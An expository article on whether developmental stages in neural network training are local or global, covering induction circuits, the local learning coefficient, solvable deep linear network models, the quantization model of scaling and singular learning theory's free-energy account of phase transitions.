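# Are developmental stages in neural network training local or global?

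## What a developmental stage is, and what it could mean for one to be local

A developmental stage in neural network training is a period between two plateaus in a measured quantity, during which the network's structure or behaviour changes recognisably. A small language model may spend one stage learning which words tend to follow which, and a later stage learning to repeat names from earlier in the text. Whether a stage is local or global depends on whether the change happens in a few parts of the network or throughout it, and on a few kinds of data or all of them. Most of the direct evidence comes from models with a few million parameters, several orders of magnitude smaller than the language models in general use.

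### Weights, loss and the induction circuit

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Together, the weights define a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves that point. A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.7 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over all positions in all the texts.

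Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Most findings about stages come from comparing successive checkpoints, so a change that begins and ends between two of them looks instantaneous, however long it took.

The language models in this literature are transformers, and their attention heads matter most here. At each position in the text, an attention head computes how strongly to draw on each earlier position and brings information from those positions to the current one. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, and a head in a later layer can use the output of heads in earlier layers.

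The induction circuit is the standard example of two layers working together. A previous-token head in the earlier layer writes into each position a record of the token just before it, and an induction head in the later layer uses those records. When the text has run A B ... A, the induction head attends to the position of B, because the record there shows that A came before it, and raises the probability that B comes next. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with the opening of a Harry Potter novel. The paper's model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and once the circuit has formed, the model predicts these pieces better after the name's first appearance. The circuit is a good test case because its place in the network, the kind of data it helps with, and the time in training when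 it appears are all known.

### Drawing the boundaries

The model in that experiment has two layers of attention heads and about three million weights. Hoogland and colleagues divided its training into five stages, whose names also appear in later work on the same architecture.

| Stage | Training steps | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Predictions come to match bigram statistics (which token tends to follow which) |
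| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | The model learns common runs of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and loss late in a text drops relative to loss early in it |
| LM5 | 17,000 onwards | The authors found no significant change |

These boundaries come from the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how degenerate the loss is around the current weights. A lower LLC means there are more ways to change the weights without changing the loss. Each boundary is where the LLC curve levels off.

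The reason for using plateaus comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner holds a probability distribution, called the posterior, over all settings of the weights. In models like neural networks, the posterior can stay in one region for a while and then shift quickly to another with a different kind of solution. This shift is a phase transition in the strict sense. While the posterior stays in one region, quantities measured there stay constant, so plateaus mark settled solutions and slopes mark the transitions between them. An actual training run has no posterior, only a single setting of the weights that changes over time, so the authors treat the connection as an analogy. In larger models, they expect slower changes separated by brief pauses, and they look for those pauses.

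The procedure smooths the LLC curve, takes its slope against the logarithm of training time, and puts a boundary wherever the slope comes close enough to zero. Where the boundaries fall depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the choice between logarithmic and plain time, and how close to zero is close enough. Still, LM1 to LM4 appear in all five runs, which started from different random seeds, though LM5 splits further in three of them.

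The choice of quantity matters at least as much. The same team trained a transformer of about 50,000 weights on linear regression problems and found four boundaries in its LLC curve. Statistics of the loss curvature detected one of the four. The number of stages in a run therefore depends on the quantity used to define them. Using one number for the whole model also creates a selection effect, since a change has to be big enough to move that number. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes to show up this way.

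### What an average can hide

The loss is also a whole-model number, and it can hide large changes on a small share of tokens. Suppose the loss falls by 4 nats on 1% of tokens, from 4.6 to 0.6. The probability the model gives the correct token there rises from about one in a hundred to better than even, but the average loss falls by only 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 nats. Now suppose a hundred such falls happen, each on a different 1% of the tokens, with one starting every thousand steps and each taking a few thousand steps to complete. The average loss then slides from 4.6 to 0.6 over roughly a hundred thousand steps, with no corner in the curve. If the later falls are spaced further apart, the curve has the familiar shape, dropping fast and then flattening.

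That curve would look the same if all the tokens had improved slowly and together, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence for either account.

Something close to the hundred-falls picture does occur on real text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens, each in its own context, across more than a hundred training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A typical token's loss sits on a high plateau, drops over a short interval, and sits on a lower plateau afterwards. They fitted each trajectory with a sigmoid,

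ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

in which Δ is the size of the drop, λ its sharpness and τ the moment at its centre. Lined up by τ, the drops have much the same shape. The values of τ follow roughly a power law, with many tokens early and fewer and fewer later on, and adding up the drops reproduces the slope of the smooth overall curve. A single sigmoid presupposes one main event per token, and the authors present it as a way of extracting that event from noisy data, with no claim that learning is exactly logistic. A stage in which much of the data improved at once should appear as a clump in the values of τ. A power law has no clumps, though a smooth fit is a blunt way to look for small ones. None of this bears on which weights did the work.

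Averaging can also hide separate events in the loss on a single token. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) point out that one prediction may depend on several skills learned at different times. The loss on a single example can change sharply along each of two directions in weight space while the sum of those changes stays smooth. They therefore split the loss by both example and direction.

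Whether one sees a single large change or a string of small ones may also depend on how far apart the checkpoints are. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) compares ordinary training of BERT, a model that fills in masked words, with a run that suppressed attention patterns matching the syntax of the sentence. In the ordinary run, the model's use of contexts of every length improved abruptly and simultaneously. In the suppressed run, these breakthroughs came one after another, starting with the longest contexts, and the loss fell smoothly. The paper cautions that the ordinary run's change came later in training, when checkpoints were further apart, so the improvements may only appear simultaneous.

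### The hypotheses

"Local" can refer to the weights or to the data, which gives more than two possible answers.

- A stage is *local in weights* if the change stays within a small part of the network. The formation of the induction circuit would qualify if the heads of the circuit did the changing and the rest of the network held roughly still.
- It is *local in data* if the change in loss or behaviour stays within a subset of inputs or tokens, such as tokens that repeat something earlier in the text.
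- It is *local in both* if one part of the network changes in response to one kind of data.
- It is *global* if it involves most of the network, most of the data, or both.
- On the *mixed* hypothesis, the network as a whole has a timetable of stages, but each stage consists of local changes that start and finish at different moments.

A change can be local in the weights without being local in the data, and vice versa. Rescaling the last layer would touch few weights but alter every prediction, while storing a rare fact as a minute adjustment to every weight would touch all of them but alter few predictions. Calling a change local in both means that it involves few weights and little of the data, and also that a particular component, such as one attention head, changed because of particular data. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*,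 Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) similarly describe their aim as finding which components respond to what structure in the data. Their results also give the most natural example of the mixed hypothesis. They plot the development of single heads against stages LM1 to LM5, and the two induction heads acquire in-context learning at different times, though a coarser description would assign them to the same stage.

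Some stages of a training run may be local and others global. LM1 looks global in data because bigram statistics help with nearly every kind of token. LM4 looks more local, since its induction circuit helps where text repeats. A change can also spread through the network over several stages. In the regression transformer, many weights in the final normalisation layer, which rescales activations just before the output, went to zero during the third and fourth stages, and the collapse reached earlier layers in the fourth.

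Locality in data has at least a principled criterion. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) consider a posterior divided between an old solution and a new one, and ask how strongly one training example affects the loss on another. During the transition, this influence includes an extra term, proportional to the difference between the two solutions' expected losses on one example multiplied by the same difference on the other. An example on which both solutions do equally well contributes nothing to this term, and the examples that contribute most are the ones that characterise the transition. The criterion ranks examples but doesn't specify how few would have to dominate for the stage to count as local. The definitions above are no more exact about what makes a part of the network "small", so locality is a matter of degree under all of them.

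### Components and directions

A "small part of the network" could mean a component, which is a subset of the weights that forms a named piece of the architecture, such as a head or a layer. It could also mean a direction, which is a line in weight space and usually doesn't correspond to a subset of the weights. One such line increases all three million weights of a small model by the same amount. Moving a distance of 1 along it changes each weight by 1/√3,000,000, or about 0.0006. This change is as local as possible when measured in directions, because it has only one dimension, yet it affects every component. Conversely, a change confined to one attention head may need thousands of directions to describe.

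The accounting for the two is nearly identical, which makes them easy to confuse. For a small training step, the change in loss is approximately the sum over weights of gradient times movement,

ΔL ≈ Σⱼ gⱼ · Δwⱼ,

so each weight gets its share of the credit. One can rotate the axes and write the same total as a sum over any full set of perpendicular directions b,

ΔL ≈ Σ_b ⟨b, g⟩ · ⟨b, Δw⟩.

The total is the same, but one way of dividing it may put nearly all of it in a single entry, while the other may spread it over millions. Kangaslahti and colleagues divide it by direction, with a correction for curvature, and describe the result as locating where in the weights a breakthrough occurs. Location here means a set of directions, which doesn't identify which attention head to examine.

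They take their directions from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its top eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most steeply. An earlier paper, *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), gives evidence of locality in these directions only. It reports that in classifiers the gradient soon lies almost entirely within the span of a few top eigenvectors, as many as there are classes, and that this subspace changes slowly.

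### Three senses of "where"

Even with the unit settled, "where did the change happen?" can mean where the weights moved, where small perturbations of the weights raise the loss, or where the function is performed. Researchers test the last of these by ablation, in which they replace a head's output with zero or with its average and see which predictions get worse.

Even with only two weights, the one that has the largest net movement can differ from the one to which the loss is most sensitive. Let L = 50x² + ½y², and train by gradient descent with a step size of 0.02, starting at x = 0.1 and y = 5. The slope in x is 100x, so each step takes x to x − 2x = −x, and x alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 indefinitely. Each step also shrinks y by 2%. After a hundred steps, x has travelled a total distance of 20 and is back at 0.1, while y has fallen to about 0.66. The loss has fallen from 13 to about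 0.7, entirely because of the change in y. Curvature and total distance travelled are both greater for x, but only y differs between the first and last checkpoints.

Real networks can behave like this. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that the loss stops falling when training continues with updates only in the high-curvature directions, where one would expect learning to happen if the gradient lies there. With updates only in the remaining directions, the loss falls as it does in ordinary training. *BSFA* (2025) scales the two kinds of update separately and reaches a similar conclusion, that the high-curvature directions mostly govern whether training is stable and the rest govern how fast the loss falls. The claim in the 2018 title now looks doubtful, at least if "happens" refers to progress.

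Sensitivity and ablation disagree for a different reason, which is that ablation changes the weights by much more. Suppose the loss is (w − 1)⁴ and training has settled at w = 1. The curvature there is zero, and changing w by 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.0001, but setting w to zero, as an ablation would, raises it by 1. Redundancy can mislead in the other direction, since removing a head does little damage if another head does the same job.

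Wang and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind when studying attention heads. Some first-layer heads predict multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent. Ablation indicated that these heads mainly predicted multigrams throughout training. Yet from about LM3 on, a version of the LLC that measures sensitivity on simple multigrams fell as steeply for these heads as for heads that had switched to other tasks. Their explanation is that the heads went from predicting simple multigrams themselves to passing information to second-layer heads that handle harder ones, such as nested brackets. Further tests that traced the information between particular heads support this. Ablation can show that multigram prediction depends on a head, but not whether the head makes the prediction itself or passes information to another head that does.

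Weights can also change before function does. Hoogland and colleagues found that during LM2, the later heads of the future induction circuit begin to read from the part of the model's internal state that the earlier heads write to. At that point, no output or attention pattern has measurably changed. Dating the circuit by its weights therefore puts its beginning one stage earlier than dating it by what it does.

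Two measures of the same sense of "stage" can also give different results. In the model that Wang and colleagues studied, the trace of the Hessian shows the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4, but not the one between LM2 and LM3. It also keeps rising after LM4, when the LLC has mostly stopped rising.

### Where the question comes from

The question took its present form in July 2023, when *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed a research programme on the online forum LessWrong. Interpretability researchers usually study what the parts of a finished network compute. The post proposed following the network through training instead, and understanding it one phase transition at a time. The practical aims were to detect when structural changes happen, to "localize these changes to a subset of the weights", and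 to place each change in the context of the network's other structures. The working hypothesis was that enough structures emerge in phase transitions, though not necessarily all, to make transitions a useful way of organising the subject. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, reviewed the post favourably but doubted that transitions should be central, since the underlying theory might explain how networks generalise with or without them.

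The post lists four ways the programme could fail. Transitions could be too infrequent, with most structure arriving gradually. They could be too frequent, occurring almost constantly in some subset of the weights, with no good way to tell which transitions are important. They could be too large, each involving most of the model, so that researchers would have to reinterpret the whole network every time. Or the structures they produce could be too isolated to combine into an explanation of the finished model.

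The phrase "too large" expresses the hypothesis that stages are global in weights. The evidence cited against it is work on low-dimensional training and on pruning. But the low-dimensional results are about directions in weight space, while the stated aim concerned a subset of the weights, so the aim could be unachievable even if those results are correct.

The list also contains a tension that the paper does not develop. The smaller the typical transition, the more transitions it takes to build a network, and the hundred falls in the averaging example are already close to "too frequent". For the programme to work, transitions have to be small enough to study individually, and few enough or similar enough for researchers to get through them.

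## Solvable models in which learning proceeds in steps

In a few simple networks, one can calculate exactly when each step of learning happens and which weights it changes. The clearest case is the deep linear network, in which every layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Extra layers don't let such a network compute anything new, because a product of matrices is itself a matrix, but they change how it learns. Training passes through long plateaus and sudden improvements, much as it does in nonlinear networks. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives formulas for these learning curves.

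### Two modes in a deep linear network

Take a network with two weight matrices, which turns an input x into the output W₂W₁x, and train it on squared error with very small steps. Suppose the inputs are whitened, which means that their components have equal variance and no correlation with each other. The only fact about the data that then affects training is the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. Like any matrix, it splits into a sum of simple pieces, its singular value decomposition:

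Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each piece, called a mode, links an input pattern v to an output pattern u, and its singular value s measures how strong the link is.

To reproduce a mode, the first layer has to pass the pattern v into the hidden layer, and the second layer has to turn the result into u. Let p and q be the strengths with which the two layers do this, so that a = pq is the strength of the link so far. Saxe and colleagues choose starting weights that give each mode its own direction in the hidden layer, perpendicular to the others. The modes then never interfere, and each one obeys

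τ dp/dt = q(s − a), τ dq/dt = p(s − a),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The product rule gives τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a). The difference p² − q² never changes, so layers that start out equal stay equal, and then p² = q² = a. That leaves

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The factor (s − a) is the remaining error, which also appears in ordinary regression. The factor a is what produces the plateau, since a weak link grows slowly because it is weak. The solution is an S-shaped curve, and a mode that starts at a₀ reaches half its final strength at

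t = (τ/2s) · ln((s − a₀)/a₀).

If the network has two modes, with s = 4 and s = 1, that both start at 0.001, and τ = 1, the strong mode reaches half strength at t = 1.04 and the weak one at t = 3.45. The loss in the table is half the sum of (s − a)² over the two modes.

| Time | Strong mode (s = 4) | Weak mode (s = 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
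| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.020 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.052 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.288 | 0.254 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.749 | 0.032 |

Between t = 1.5 and t = 2, the loss hardly changes, but the weak mode more than doubles. The network is close to a saddle point, a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. At this saddle, the strong mode is fully learned and the weak mode is at zero. Saxe and colleagues note that every stationary point of this loss except the best solutions is a saddle, so training can slow down but can't get stuck permanently.

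The steps come from multiplying the layers together. With a single weight matrix, the equation would be τ da/dt = s − a. Both modes would then reach half strength at the same time, t = 0.69, with no plateau.

The loss also falls in separate drops only if the singular values are well separated. If the two values were 1 and 0.9, the modes would reach half strength at times 3.45 and 3.78. Each mode would take more than two units of time to go from 10% to 90% strength, so the two rises would overlap almost completely and the loss would show a single drop. A single stage in the loss curve can therefore contain several steps, even if those steps are independent.

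The formula assumes an aligned start for mathematical convenience. Ordinary small random weights mix the modes, which at first compete for the hidden layer. Saxe and colleagues simulated training from such weights on 32 input patterns whose output features came from a branching tree. The formula still described the learning curves reasonably well, though learning was somewhat delayed. A network with nonlinear units behaved similarly on the same task, but they expect this similarity to depend on the problem.

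### One direction, most of the weights

While a mode rises, p and q grow together and the other modes hardly move. The weights therefore move along a straight line, so the change is as local as possible when measured by the number of directions involved.

The same step can be global when measured in individual weights. Suppose the network has 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 100 outputs, and therefore 20,000 weights. Let r be the mode's direction in the hidden layer. The step adds a multiple of rvᵀ to the first matrix and a multiple of urᵀ to the second. If every entry of u, v and r is 0.1 or −0.1, every entry of those two products is 0.01 or −0.01. For the strong mode, p and q rise from about 0.03 to 2, so each of the 20,000 weights changes by about 0.02, and all hidden units contribute equally.

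If r instead happened to point along a single hidden unit, the step would change only the 100 weights into that unit and the 100 weights out of it. The two networks would still compute the same function at every moment of training, because rotating the hidden layer of a linear network doesn't change its output. The two cases therefore can't be told apart from the loss curve or the network's behaviour. In this model, r depends on the starting weights and not on the data.

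The data affected by the step depend on v. When the mode gains strength Δa, the output for an input x changes by Δa · (v·x) · u, so the step affects every input that isn't perpendicular to v. If the inputs spread over all directions, it affects almost all of them. Suppose instead that the data consist of four items (a sparrow, an eagle, an oak and a pine), each with its own input unit. A mode that separates animals from plants has v = (½, ½, −½, −½) and changes the output for all four. A mode that separates the sparrow from the eagle has v = (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and doesn't change the output for either tree. The second step is more local in data, although both steps have the same form in the weights.

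### From saddle to saddle in nonlinear networks

A hidden layer with nonlinear units can't be rotated freely, so individual units can matter. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how two-layer networks learn when their weights start very close to zero.

At the start, every unit is dormant, meaning its weights are so small that it adds almost nothing to the output. Dormant units don't influence one another, because the gradient on each depends only on the residual, the part of the target that the network doesn't yet reproduce. Each unit first turns towards a direction in which its output correlates well with the residual, and its size grows at a rate set by that correlation. The first unit to reach a size of about 1 becomes active, and the loss drops. The active units then settle together into the best solution available to them. This changes the residual,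 and the remaining dormant units start turning towards directions that correlate with the new one. The network thus moves from one saddle to the next, with some units active at each saddle and the rest near zero.

The length of the wait depends on how many weights a unit multiplies together. If θ is the vector of a unit's weights and U its correlation with the residual, the size grows as

d‖θ‖/dt ∝ κ ‖θ‖^(κ−1) U,

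where κ is 2 for a simple unit with one layer of weights in and one out, and 3 for some attention heads. To become active, a unit has to accumulate a certain amount of correlation over time. Starting from a size of 0.001, that amount is about 7 for κ = 2 and about 1,000 for κ = 3.

The part of the network that changes in a step depends on the architecture. In a simplified transformer with linear attention and rank-one heads, the heads activate one at a time, and each learns one principal component of the inputs. In a fully connected linear network, Kunin and colleagues had to replace units with directions because the hidden units can mix freely, so no step corresponds to a single unit.

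Their most detailed nonlinear example is addition on a clock face, where the numbers wrap around. The network represents the task as a sum of waves. In one experiment with 20 numbers and 18 hidden units, the encoding contained three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. By the end of training, the units had split into groups, one per frequency. Each step is therefore local in components, because it involves one group of units, but global in data, because every wave contributes to the answer for every pair of numbers. In the sparrow and eagle example, by contrast, a step could involve every hidden unit but only two items.

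Kunin and colleagues prove that their scheme matches gradient descent for diagonal linear networks, a simpler kind in which each input has its own pair of weights. For other networks, they have no such proof and rely on simulations and agreement with earlier analyses. For the clock-face task, they also assume that a whole group of units activates at once, whereas the general scheme activates one unit at a time. They point out that real loss curves often show no steps, so the scheme may cover only some kinds of training.

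The size of the initial weights is one reason for the difference. Wide networks with large initial weights can learn while each weight barely moves. The network then behaves as if it were linear in its weights, and no small factor has to grow before the others can. But *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) cites reports of stepwise loss curves outside toy models, in convolutional networks and vision transformers under suitable settings. It also describes work by Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) that covers linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention networks in one framework. In that framework, training moves between sets of weights that gradient descent could never leave if it started exactly inside them. For example, in the equation for a mode, a link with a strength of exactly zero stays at zero.

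Rawal and DeWeese's own theory describes the first escape from the starting point in networks of any depth. In their setup, the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the rest with weights of ordinary size. The length of the first plateau doesn't depend on ε if r = 1, grows as log(1/ε) if r = 2, and grows as 1/ε^(r−2) if r is 3 or more. With four small-weight layers, making their initial weights ten times smaller makes the plateau a hundred times longer. Adding layers with ordinary-sized weights changes only the constant factors. All the small-weight layers take part in the escape, and each changes by an amount comparable to its starting size. The step therefore extends through several layers, even though only one signal grows.

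They also found that several features can leave the saddle together. Their target function is a sum of nonlinear features, each of which depends on one direction in the input. When the network has a single output, all the features grow at once, in proportions that the target and the input correlations fix. This fits the linear theory, where a single output gives a correlation matrix with one row and therefore only one mode, however many features the target contains. So one step in learning can involve several features that a researcher would list separately. The result covers only the first escape, and only targets that correlate with the raw inputs, so it doesn't show whether later steps would separate the features.

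### Many skills, one smooth curve

A large language model presumably learns far more than two or three things. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that it learns them in discrete units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and the model either has it or doesn't. Training picks up the skills in order of usefulness, and the share of samples that use the k-th skill follows a power law:

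p_k ∝ k^−(α+1).

Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss from b to c on the samples that use it and changes nothing elsewhere. Once the model has the first n skills, the avoidable loss that remains is

(b − c) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + ...) ∝ n^−α, approximately.

The network learns each skill abruptly, but the average loss falls as a smooth power law in the number of skills learned. To get the loss as a function of training time, Michaud and colleagues assume that learning skill k takes a number of steps proportional to 1/p_k. The avoidable loss then falls as t^(−α/(α+1)).

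The main toy experiment used α = 0.4, which makes the tenth skill 25 times rarer than the first and the hundredth about 630 times rarer. If the first takes 1,000 steps to learn, the tenth takes 25,000 and the hundredth about 630,000. Going from ten skills to a hundred cuts the avoidable loss by about 60%, in ninety separate jumps.

The rule that learning time goes as one over frequency began as an assumption, but one can derive it in a model close to the deep linear network. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws in the multitask sparse parity problem*, write the network's output as a sum over skills. Each skill has two weights of its own, which multiply a function that gives the right answer on that skill's samples and zero on all others. The product of the two weights, R_k, then follows

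dR_k/dt = 2η p_k R_k (S − R_k),

where S is its target value and η the learning rate. Apart from the factor p_k, this is the equation for a mode. A skill used half as often follows the same S-curve at half the speed.

The 1/frequency rule may still be wrong for real networks. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. Within the model, that would mean networks learn rare skills earlier than the rule predicts.

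Michaud and colleagues assume that each sample depends on at most one skill, and call such samples monogenic, after inherited traits that depend on a single gene. This assumption makes the stages local in data, because each skill has its own set of samples and learning it changes the loss only on those samples. The size of the set depends on the skill's rank. With α = 0.4, the first skill covers about a third of all samples and the hundredth about 0.05%, so even in this model the earliest stages involve a lot of the data.

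Most tokens in natural text don't seem to be monogenic. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens in language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings). The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several, as one would expect if several skills contributed. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, since there was only one training run per size. The single-token drops that Wang, Yang and colleagues found seem to fit the model better, but that study followed tokens through training instead of across model sizes. Michaud and colleagues regard discreteness as their riskiest assumption and suggest that a gradual process might explain the data more simply. They also doubt that skills are independent, since some may depend on others.

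None of these assumptions makes the stages local in weights. The definition of a quantum describes it as a "computational module", which suggests a compact part of the network, but the derivation of the power law uses only frequencies and losses. To account for network size, the model assumes that every skill takes up the same number of weights, without specifying which weights or whether they are close together.

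Nam and colleagues fitted one constant in their equations to an ordinary network that learned a single skill, and then predicted fairly well when a network with 1,000 hidden units would learn each of five skills. In the equations, each skill has two weights of its own, so each step is local in weights by construction. The ordinary network's learning curves look much the same, even though it has no weights reserved for any skill.

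Pruning gives more direct evidence. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks on two unrelated families of skills, then removed the neurons that mattered least to one family. After a little retraining, the pruned networks could often still partly perform the other family. The overlap between the two families varied with the random seed, and a training penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero made it possible to separate them. Skills with entirely separate data can therefore still share neurons, and whether they do depends partly on chance and the training method.

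### Parts that have to work together

The factor a in the mode equation is a simple case of a general effect. When several parts are useful only in combination, the gradient on each part depends on how far the others have developed. In an attention head, for example, the query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on, so attending to the right places doesn't help if the head passes on noise.

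Strip this down to four numbers whose product should equal 1, with the loss L = ½(1 − w₁w₂w₃w₄)². The downhill push on w₁ is

(1 − w₁w₂w₃w₄) · w₂w₃w₄.

If all four start at 0.1, the push is about 0.001. For a single number being trained alone to reach 1, it would be 0.9. When all four reach 0.5, the push is about 0.12, more than a hundred times its initial value. Under continuous gradient descent, going from 0.1 to 0.5 takes about 48 units of time, and the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.44. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 takes less than 2 units, and the loss falls to 0.06. The loss curve looks like a plateau followed by a steep drop, though all four numbers rise smoothly from the start.

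With vectors, there is an extra twist. Let the target be a matrix abᵀ, and let the model be xyᵀ with x and y random at first. On squared error, x changes as

dx/dt = (b·y)a − |y|²x.

The first term pulls x towards the target a in proportion to the overlap between y and b, which is about a tenth for two random directions in 100 dimensions. The second term shrinks x, most of which is initially irrelevant to the target. The loss can therefore fall a little early as the irrelevant parts shrink, then level off, then drop once the useful parts have reinforced each other. If the target needs nearly as many directions as there are dimensions, the starting vectors already overlap with it substantially, and the plateau can disappear.

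The induction circuit fits this description. The induction head can do little until a previous-token head exists, and the previous-token head lowers the loss much less until another component uses its output. The slow part should therefore begin before behaviour visibly changes, which fits the early change that Hoogland and colleagues found in the later heads during LM2.

On this account, the parts that change together are those whose effects multiply, and they may be in different layers. The natural unit of a stage would be a circuit, which is larger than a single component but can be much smaller than the whole network. Other groups of parts may be learning at the same time, each on its own curve, and one early part may serve several later ones.

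### The dispute over the term "phase transition"

Physicists use "phase transition" for something more specific than an abrupt change. In the textbook case, a control parameter such as temperature crosses a threshold, and a different state then has the lowest free energy. For water, that state is ice below 0°C and liquid above it.

With the four numbers, by contrast, the sudden drop in loss comes entirely from the growing gradient. No control parameter crosses a threshold, and the weights move continuously down a loss surface that stays the same throughout. This led to an objection to the developmental interpretability programme. According to the objection, induction heads probably do produce S-shaped loss curves in some models, but the need for several parts to work together would explain those curves without any change in the minimum of an energy. Writers should therefore make clear whether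 they mean only that a curve was S-shaped or are making a claim about mechanism, which needs its own evidence.

Researchers in the programme replied by distinguishing two meanings. In a dynamical transition, training is influenced for a while by one critical point of the loss, where the gradient is zero, and then by another. The two-mode network clearly qualifies, since it moves from near (0, 0) to near (4, 0) and then to (4, 1), and the four numbers qualify too. The plateaus may be less clear in larger networks, but the researchers think the description can still be reasonable.

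The other meaning is a shift of the Bayesian posterior as the amount of data grows. This one does correspond to a phase transition in the physicist's sense, with the posterior in place of the distribution over physical states. The researchers agreed that the link between the two meanings isn't obvious. They argued that one can look for a Bayesian transition behind a dynamical one by comparing local learning coefficients before and after it. They were fairly confident that such transitions exist outside toy models, but accepted in 2023 that nobody had yet established this.

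The reply answers the objection that the term has no precise meaning, but the point about evidence still stands. An S-shaped loss curve can support a claim about the path that training took, but further measurements are needed to show that a Bayesian transition underlies it.

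## What singular learning theory predicts about the place of a stage

Singular learning theory (SLT) is the branch of Bayesian statistics that deals with models like neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same function. The Bayesian phase transitions described earlier come from this theory, and a formula by its founder, Sumio Watanabe, gives the amount of data each one takes. The formula doesn't specify which weights or data a transition involves, but the theory does predict local stages under an extra assumption about the loss.

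### Degeneracy as a volume

To put a number on degeneracy, the freedom to change the weights without changing the loss, take a minimum of the loss and a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The volume shrinks as ε does, and the LLC is the exponent λ in

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

If the loss is u² + v², the settings within the tolerance form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. A single weight with loss u² has a range of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. In general, d weights with an ordinary bowl-shaped loss give d/2. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. A weight with loss u⁴ adds only 1/4, because it can move further within the tolerance than a weight with loss u². With ε = 0.0001, it can reach 0.1 under u⁴ but only 0.01 under u².

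The LLC, λ, is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves, as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) explains. At some minima, the volume has an additional factor of (−log ε)^(m−1), where the whole number m is the multiplicity.

Steepness doesn't affect the exponent. The loss 100u² confines a weight ten times more tightly than u² does, but both have an LLC of 1/2. This is one way the LLC differs from measures based on the Hessian. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the paper that defined stages LM1 to LM5, points out that the Hessian's trace ignores degenerate directions. The Hessian's rank does count them, but it is the same for a weight with loss u⁴ as for a weight with no effect at all.

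Lau and colleagues also prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. For example, rotating weight space until no axis corresponds to an individual weight would not change the LLC. This is a good property for a measure of complexity, but it means the LLC of a whole network can't show which weights a stage involves.

### When the posterior moves

The posterior probability of a region of weights is proportional to the integral of exp(−nL(w)) over that region, weighted by the prior, where n is the number of samples and L the average loss. Only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the region's minimum contribute much, and they fill a volume of about n^(−λ). The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL) · n^(−λ), where L is now the loss at the minimum. Minus the natural logarithm of this is the free energy,

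F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Watanabe proved a precise version, with further terms that grow more slowly or stay constant. Nearly all of the posterior sits in the region with the lowest free energy. If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower LLC has the lower free energy. *Patterning* (2026) calls this principle internal model selection.

Otherwise the two terms compete. Suppose a new solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than the old one and an LLC that is higher by 5. It wins when

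0.01 n > 5 log n,

which happens at about n = 4,170. The change is fairly abrupt. At 3,640 samples, the odds are about 100 to 1 against the new solution, and at 4,690 they are about 100 to 1 in its favour. The smaller terms can move the date somewhat. A constant of 5 in favour of the old solution, for example, would delay the crossing to about 4,730.

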